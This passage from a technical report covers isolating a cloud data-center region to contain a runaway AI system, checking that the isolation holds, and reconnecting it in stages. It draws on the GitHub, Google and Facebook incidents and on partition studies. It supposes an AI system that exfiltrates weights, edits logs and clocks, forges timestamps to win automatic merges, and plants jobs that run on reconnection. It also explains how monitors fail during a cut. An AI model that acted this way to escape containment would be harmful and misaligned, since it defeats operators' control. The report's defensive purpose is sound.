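GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to choose the primary, the copy that accepts changes, for each of its databases. During the cut, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and began promoting West Coast databases to primary. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the West Coast databases. But the East Coast databases held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, so neither side had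 a complete record.

Orchestrator worked as GitHub had configured it. A majority vote can select the primary copy, but that copy will still be missing any data that had not reached it.

By the time GitHub's engineers understood the problem, the West Coast databases had taken in more than 30 minutes of new data. The engineers decided to keep that data and rebuild the East Coast databases to include it, even though applications in the east became very slow because every change had to cross the country. They also paused some services to protect the data. Restoring terabytes from backups took hours. All the primaries were back in the east by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of the copies that served reads were still hours behind, so users saw a mix of old and new data. Afterwards GitHub had to work through more than five million queued notifications to other software. Its systems dropped about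 200,000 of them because they had expired.

GitHub reported no permanent loss of user data, but it was still reconciling the stranded changes when it published its analysis nine days later. One of its busiest databases had 954 of them. Users had already repeated some of these changes, and GitHub expected to have to ask other users what they wanted.

The disruption lasted about 2,000 times as long as the cut. That ratio wouldn't hold for a longer cut, but a region isolated for a day could accumulate far more than a few seconds' worth of conflicting changes. GitHub responded by preventing Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions.

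### How often systems fail badly

Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, studied 136 failures caused by network partitions in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file stores and job schedulers. They took 88 from developers' bug reports and 16 from published results from the testing tool Jepsen, and found the other 32 with their own tool. They classed about 80% as catastrophic, meaning that the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, though their counts for each system add up to 104 of 136, or 76%. Data loss was the most common result.

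The researchers left out bug reports that developers had marked as minor, and their sample didn't include cuts that caused no failure, so the figure doesn't mean that four out of five cuts end in catastrophe.

Around 90% of the failures gave users no warning, and 21% caused damage that remained after the network recovered. Blocking users from one side during a planned cut isn't a reliable safeguard, because 64% of the failures required either no user activity during the network partition or user activity on only one side.

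Another 29% involved partial network partitions, in which two groups of machines can't reach each other but a third group can reach both. In MongoDB, for example, two replicas that had lost contact kept taking leadership from each other because a third machine that helped decide elections could still reach both. Operators create the same conditions when they close a region's links one at a time or leave customers' private lines open. In a follow-up study of 12 systems, *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues found that partly cutting off a single machine could cause catastrophic failures. Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues extended the study to 13 systems in *Partial Network Partitioning* (2022) and attributed the failures mainly to design flaws.

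Developers had resolved nearly 80% of the problems from the bug reports by the time of the 2018 study, so current versions should be safer. But such faults can last for years. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lease bugs reported in 2016 were still open in HashiCorp's version of Raft, a common method for electing leaders.

### When silence looks like death

A program that supervises other machines can't distinguish a crashed machine from an unreachable one. Alquraan and colleagues describe a case in Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large datasets. The resource manager lost contact with the program running a task, treated it as failed and started the task again elsewhere. The first program was still working, so the client received two results. Running a task twice does little harm if the task is to index web pages, but running a payroll job twice could pay everyone twice.

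After a region-wide cut, supervisors on both sides may at the same time replace whatever they can no longer reach on the other side. The replacements started outside the region may include AI workloads if nobody has turned off their failover. In RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, a new machine that couldn't reach the others formed its own cluster, and the two clusters stayed separate even after the network recovered.

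Safety monitors can fail in the opposite way, by doing nothing. A monitor outside the region that reads an AI system's logs stops receiving them when the cut happens. If its software raises an alarm only when a bad report arrives, it will keep showing a normal status. If it treats every missing report as an alarm, staff may get thousands at once and overlook a real one. It would help to show the age of the last report beside each reading, and to keep a second monitor inside the region that can stop machines without outside approval.

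Engineers say that a device fails open or fails closed when it loses its controller. The meaning depends on the device. When they fail open, a door unlocks, a login system accepts everyone, and a valve lets liquid through. Many devices can instead keep their last setting.

| System | Danger if it fails open | Danger if it fails closed | Danger if it keeps its last setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center door | An intruder walks in and reconnects a cable | Technicians can't reach the equipment | A badge canceled after the cut still works |
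| Login system | Anyone can log in, including the AI system | Staff lose control of the machines | Deleted accounts still work |
| Cooling-water valve | The system wastes water or cools too much | Servers overheat | Cooling is too weak when the load rises |
| Gas valve on a factory burner | Gas flows with nobody controlling it | Production stops | The burner runs at the wrong heat |

No single rule suits all four. Doors should always let people out, but a guard with a mechanical key can control who comes in. Cooling valves should usually fail open and gas valves closed.

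Factories and utilities normally control fast or dangerous equipment with a computer on site, and a cloud service may only send it targets and schedules. If the connection is cut, the on-site computer can usually keep following the last target safely for a few minutes. But if a cloud program opens a valve and is due to close it ten minutes later, a cut in between will stop the close command from arriving. It is safer to send a single command to open the valve for ten minutes, so that the on-site computer can close it without the cloud.

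If a factory has a private line to a controller in the isolated region and an internet connection to a standby in another region, both controllers may send commands to the same machine after the cut. Fencing works well here because the machine can receive commands from both, so it can follow the controller with the higher fencing number and ignore the other.

### What operators can prepare

Operators can reduce the damage by choosing in advance which side of each system should remain the official one. In an AI emergency this should normally be the outside, which they still trust and most users can reach. They can put the five replicas in three regions, two in each of the first two and one in the third, so that isolating any one region leaves at least three outside. With this placement, every change has to wait for a reply from another region, even during normal operation.

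Changing the arrangement during an emergency is harder. If three of the five replicas are inside, adding replicas outside means copying the data. For a database of almost 5 TB, the size of GitHub's largest, that would take about an hour at 10 Gbit/s. Removing replicas inside takes only seconds but is easy to get wrong. If operators remove one, two remain on each side, and neither side has the three of four votes it needs. They have to remove two, which leaves one inside and two outside. The outside can then continue, but only while both of its replicas work.

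Operators must make this change before the cut, because it needs approval from a majority of replicas. After the cut, they could only force the two outside replicas to start accepting changes on their own. That would abandon any data stored only on the inside replicas, which would keep running as a separate, competing copy of the system. Operators should use this override only for services that can't wait, and record which services they used it for.

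Stopping automatic promotion across regions would have spared GitHub most of its trouble. Operators can do this in seconds if they have prepared a switch for it. But users outside the isolated region then can't change any database whose primary is inside it until a person promotes a copy. If each promotion takes two minutes, ten engineers would need an hour for 300 databases. Operators could exempt databases that confirm a change only after storing it in another region, since their standby copies should be complete. The provider can't do any of this for databases that customers run themselves, so those customers need a warning or a standing plan.

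Making a system read-only avoids conflicts. Ideally, operators stop all changes in the region, wait for the copies elsewhere to catch up, and then cut the links, so that both sides hold the same data. But the links stay open during the wait, which gives an AI system more time to send out model weights. If that may be happening, operators should cut the links first, then use the management network to make the databases inside read-only, and reconcile a few minutes of changes afterward. Read-only mode also stops an AI system with ordinary credentials from altering customers' records, though not one with administrator rights. Customers can still read the data, so each page should show when it was last updated, because a doctor might otherwise rely on an outdated dose.

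Operators should always record the time of the cut, which takes almost no effort. One person can write down when each link closed, using a clock outside the region. A region-wide cut may take ten minutes, so the record should include the first and last closing times. Operators should also save each database's position in its own log of changes, because clocks can disagree and an AI system might alter the clocks. They should stop the software from deleting old logs, since GitHub could identify its stranded changes only because it had kept its logs.

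These records also protect against automatic merging. Alquraan and colleagues found several databases that settled conflicts with simple rules, such as keeping the change with the latest timestamp or the log with the most entries. An AI system in the isolated region could have its changes kept under either rule by writing false timestamps or many extra entries. Operators should turn such rules off before they restore any link, and treat every change made in the isolated region after the cut as suspect until someone has checked it.

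## Checking that the isolation holds, and reconnecting

After operators close every path they know about, they still have to check whether anything can get out of the region, even over a slow or obscure link. If the region is later safe to reconnect, they have to restore its traffic gradually, because restoring it all at once could overload the region for hours.

### How to look for an open path

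The most direct check is to send a probe, a harmless message, and see whether it arrives. Staff bring a freshly installed computer into the region, connect it to the same switches as the suspect servers and try to reach a listening computer outside. Colleagues outside also try to reach machines in the region. If nothing reaches the listening computer, staff should send the same probe from a region that is still connected. If that fails too, the listening computer is probably broken, and the first result doesn't show that the region is isolated.

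| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probes from both sides | One kind of traffic can't cross between two particular places | Other kinds of traffic and other starting points |
| Traffic counters at the border | How many bytes cross each port | Links that bypass those routers, such as a modem |
| Outside views of BGP routes | Whether other networks still have a route to the region | Outgoing packets, the backbone and private lines |
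| Light levels on fiber | Whether light reaches the end of a particular fiber | Backup fibers, copper cables and wireless links |
| Physical inspection | Which visible cables are still in their ports | Mislabeled cables and devices hidden inside other equipment |

Border routers count the bytes that pass through each port, and the counts should stop rising after the cut. Operators should read the counters on the routers outside the region, which the AI system is less likely to control. Sampled traffic records are a poor substitute. If a router records one packet in 1,000, a ten-packet message has about a 1% chance of appearing in its records.

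Operators can check BGP routes from outside using public route collectors, which gather announcements from many networks. If a collector still lists a route to the region's addresses, the operators have to find out which router is announcing it.

Technicians should measure light at the far end of a fiber, outside the region. A laser inside may keep shining into a cable that someone has unplugged further along, so a reading near the laser could be misleading.

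Logs from the suspect machines are weak evidence because the AI system may be able to alter them. A log with no outgoing traffic shouldn't make anyone more confident that the system is contained, since a system that had escaped could have edited the log to look the same. A log that does show outgoing traffic is still worth investigating.

Automation or a technician's mistake could reopen a link after the initial checks, so the probes and counters should keep running for as long as the isolation lasts.

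### The odds of missing a path

Suppose a region has 40 paths, and responders close each one with 99% reliability. If the errors are independent, the probability that they close all 40 is:

0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.67

With 40 paths, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one stays open. For the 122 paths in the earlier inventory, the probability of closing them all is 29%. To be 99% sure of closing all 40, responders would need a failure rate of at most about one path in 4,000.

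A second check helps a lot if it is independent. If inspectors find 90% of the paths that the first team left open, the chance that a given path stays open falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The probability that all 40 are closed rises to 96%.

Errors with a common cause change these figures. Suppose one command closes all 40 ports, and 1% of the time it fails completely. Each path is still 99% reliable. The probability of closing them all is now also 99%, but a failure leaves all 40 open. If no two paths ever failed together, the probability of closing them all would be 60%. The reliability of each path therefore isn't enough to calculate this probability, although the average number of open paths is 0.4 in every case.

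Correlation does the most harm when the cut and the check share an error. If the inspectors use the same inventory as the people who made the cut, nobody closes or inspects a path missing from that inventory. The second check adds nothing for such errors, and the 96% falls back toward 67%.

A Google data center in London had a similar failure in its power supply on October 20, 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), staff had opened the breaker on one of its two main power feeds to make repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. Two redundant controllers should have started the generators, but both ran the same logic and relied on the same sensors, which were on the utility's side of the open breaker. The sensors detected voltage on a feed that no longer supplied the building, so neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Two monitors that share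 a sensor could likewise give the same wrong reading for an isolated region.

Operators can estimate how many paths they have overlooked by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 30 paths and the second finds 32, with 24 in common. The second team found 80% of the first team's paths. If its 32 paths are also 80% of all the paths, there are 40 in total. Together the teams found 38, so about two are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things. To reduce that risk, one team could start from bills and contracts and the other from the building itself.

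### What the drills have tested

Facebook has published the most detailed account of practicing for the loss of a data center. Its first drain tests moved only web traffic, but they took more than 10 hours because engineers kept discovering new dependencies. By 2018 the company ran several tests a week, at different times of day, on whichever data center had gone longest without one. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that the tests revealed dependencies more reliably than analyzing logs did. Even then, new software kept causing unexpected problems.

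They compare Facebook's quarterly storm tests to Google's DiRT and Amazon's GameDay, annual exercises that last several days. Google and Amazon completely disconnect or shut down one or more data centers during these exercises and practice everything from detecting the failure to recovering from it.

Such drills test whether the rest of the company can manage without a data center. A data center could pass even if a forgotten link were still carrying data out, because no service would depend on that link. No provider seems to have published a drill that measured whether a program inside an isolated region could get a message out. There also seem to be no published results from a drill that cut every private line and management link, or from one that required staff to treat the region's data and credentials as suspect when they reconnected it. OpenAI had agents attack its research environment,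 but that environment is much smaller than a region.

During a storm test at a small site, a better drill would have a security team with administrator rights try to send a short message to an outside computer set up to receive it. The organizers could also plant ten harmless open paths for the inspectors to find. If the inspectors found nine, the operators would have some evidence for a figure like the 90% assumed above.

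After the London failure, Google had the site's staff practice their updated emergency procedure twice per shift. A region's staff could not disconnect it that often, but they could regularly practice finding the right ports and preparing the filters without activating them.

### When it is safe to reconnect

Operators should agree on the criteria for reconnecting before customers start pressing them to hurry. At a minimum:

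1. Responders know how the AI system got out of control and have closed that route, and a separate team has tried and failed to reopen it.
2. They have stopped every copy and program that the system started, including any outside the region.
3. They have replaced every credential it could have read.
4. They can cut the region off again within minutes.

OpenAI would not have met the first criterion when it resumed testing in early July 2026.

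Responders can check whether the model weights have changed by comparing each file's cryptographic hash with one recorded before the incident and kept elsewhere. Even if the hashes match, the model could be dangerous because of its training. Responders who suspect the model itself should remove its weights before restoring any link.

Keys that administrators revoked during the cut may still work in the region, so operators should deliver the revocations first and test that the old keys fail before they allow other traffic.

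Stored programs are harder to check. An AI system could have left scheduled jobs, startup scripts or altered container images that run when the network returns. Searching for them is slow and could miss some, so it is safer to erase any machine the system controlled and reinstall its software from a trusted copy. Staff should bring the latest software versions into the region. In London, some machines that Google was rebuilding couldn't reach the outside servers that supply software updates, so they started with an older version.

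### One link first, then services in order

The first connection should be a single link that allows traffic only to listed destinations and strictly limits outgoing speed. At 10 Mbit/s, for example, sending out a large model's weights would take more than a few days. Staff can watch for machines that try to send anything unexpected, while someone stands beside the cable, ready to unplug it. A day without such attempts doesn't prove that reconnecting is safe, because an AI system might wait for the faster links to return.

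Most services inside the region will still be running, so reconnecting mainly means reopening traffic between them and the outside. A reasonable order would be:

| Stage | What operators reconnect | What they check before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming credential revocations and security updates | Old keys no longer work |
| 2 | DNS and outside monitoring | Monitors receive new reports from every zone |
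| 3 | Copying of files and reconciled databases, at a limited speed | The backlog is shrinking and other traffic has enough capacity |
| 4 | Internal services that customers' applications depend on | Error rates are normal |
| 5 | Customers' traffic, starting with a small share | Each increase leaves response times normal |
| 6 | Automatic failover, autoscaling and queued jobs | No suspect workload restarts |

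Facebook once restored services in the wrong order during a drain test. Web traffic began returning at minute 55, but an internal service it needed stayed offline until minute 375. Errors rose in proportion to the web traffic and stopped only when the operator restored that internal service. Facebook then added this dependency to its written procedure. The procedure for restoring user-facing traffic at one data center had 68 tasks and 93 dependencies.

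Draining web traffic took 10 minutes, and restoring it took 50. Draining spreads the load over many data centers, while restoring sends it all to one, whose caches (temporary stores of frequently used data) are out of date. Restoring everything took two hours.

Copying data also needs a limit. In another Facebook incident, a storage system that had been cut off tried to catch up at more than ten times its normal rate and left too little network capacity for other services. If a system copies data at *m* times the normal rate while new changes keep arriving at the normal rate, the time it needs to catch up is:

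catch-up time = length of the cut / (*m* − 1)

After a 24-hour cut, a system copying at three times the normal rate would need 12 hours to catch up. At one and a half times the normal rate, it would need two days.

Some work will still be unfinished after customers can connect again. When fiber maintenance caused congestion in Google's Oregon region on August 20, 2026, engineers drained traffic and later returned it in stages, according to Google Cloud (2026). Live requests worked again after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Some services then had to work through queued tasks, and a few long-running operations had to release locks that were blocking other changes.

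If technicians have cut the power to any racks, those racks will take longer to restore. In London, power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but many storage devices had shut down abruptly. Engineers held back other services while the storage recovered and didn't start readmitting traffic until 11:45.

### When overload outlasts its cause

The load limits are there mainly to prevent metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term for computer systems in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

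Suppose a service can handle 300 requests per second and normally receives 200. If a program gets no answer in time, it tries again up to twice. A short interruption makes every request time out, so the 200 new requests per second grow to as many as 600 attempts. The service then spends its capacity on answers that arrive too late, which causes more retries. This can continue after the interruption ends. To be sure of breaking the cycle, operators would have to keep new requests below 100 per second, so that three attempts at each would fit within the capacity.

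*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar danger with caches. A database that can handle 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If the cache is lost, all 3,000 go to the database. Companies deliberately run their systems in this vulnerable state because it is cheaper. A region isolated for a day could reconnect with many of its cache entries expired while every customer is trying to get back in.

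Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages over a decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. In most cases engineers had to reduce the load, for example by rejecting requests. The researchers relied mostly on public incident reports, which companies tend to publish only for serious outages, so typical cases may be shorter. Amazon's trouble renewing its server leases in October 2025 followed the same pattern.

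Marc Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, welcomed the attention to these failures but thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new the idea was, noting that people in control engineering, healthcare and operations research already knew of similar problems. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine mathematical models with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. A provider could use this approach to choose load limits before it reconnects a region.

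### Google's outage of June 12, 2025

Google faced this kind of overload while recovering from the faulty policy record that spread to all its regions within seconds. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces Google's full report. The error was in new code for Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within its limits. Google had added the code on May 29, one region at a time, but this rollout didn't reveal the error because the faulty part ran only when it received a certain kind of policy.

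At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, the new policy record, which had blank fields, triggered that part of the code, and Service Control started crashing repeatedly in every region.

| Time after the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | An emergency switch was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The switch had taken effect everywhere |
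| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The Iowa region recovered |

The switch turned off the faulty part of the policy check. Google had built the switch in advance and found the cause quickly, but still needed 40 minutes to apply it worldwide. A company that plans to use a similar switch to stop an AI workload everywhere should measure how long its own rollout takes.

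Smaller regions recovered first. In Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google hadn't programmed them to wait a random time before retrying, or to wait longer after each failure. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to databases that span several regions. If a region were isolated, operators would have to restore its backbone links before they could use those databases to relieve it. According to Google's preliminary account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), regions outside Iowa recovered in about two hours and the whole incident lasted three.

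The first public notice was late because the outage had also disabled Google's status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google's cloud and failed too. Operators who isolate a region should therefore host their announcements and monitoring on systems that don't depend on that region.

Afterwards, Google decided to make Service Control fail open, so that requests can still go through if one of its checks breaks. This should prevent many ordinary outages, but during a reconnection it might let a suspended account back in. Operators should also block suspect accounts with a separate control that fails closed, and keep it in place until they finish reconnecting the region.
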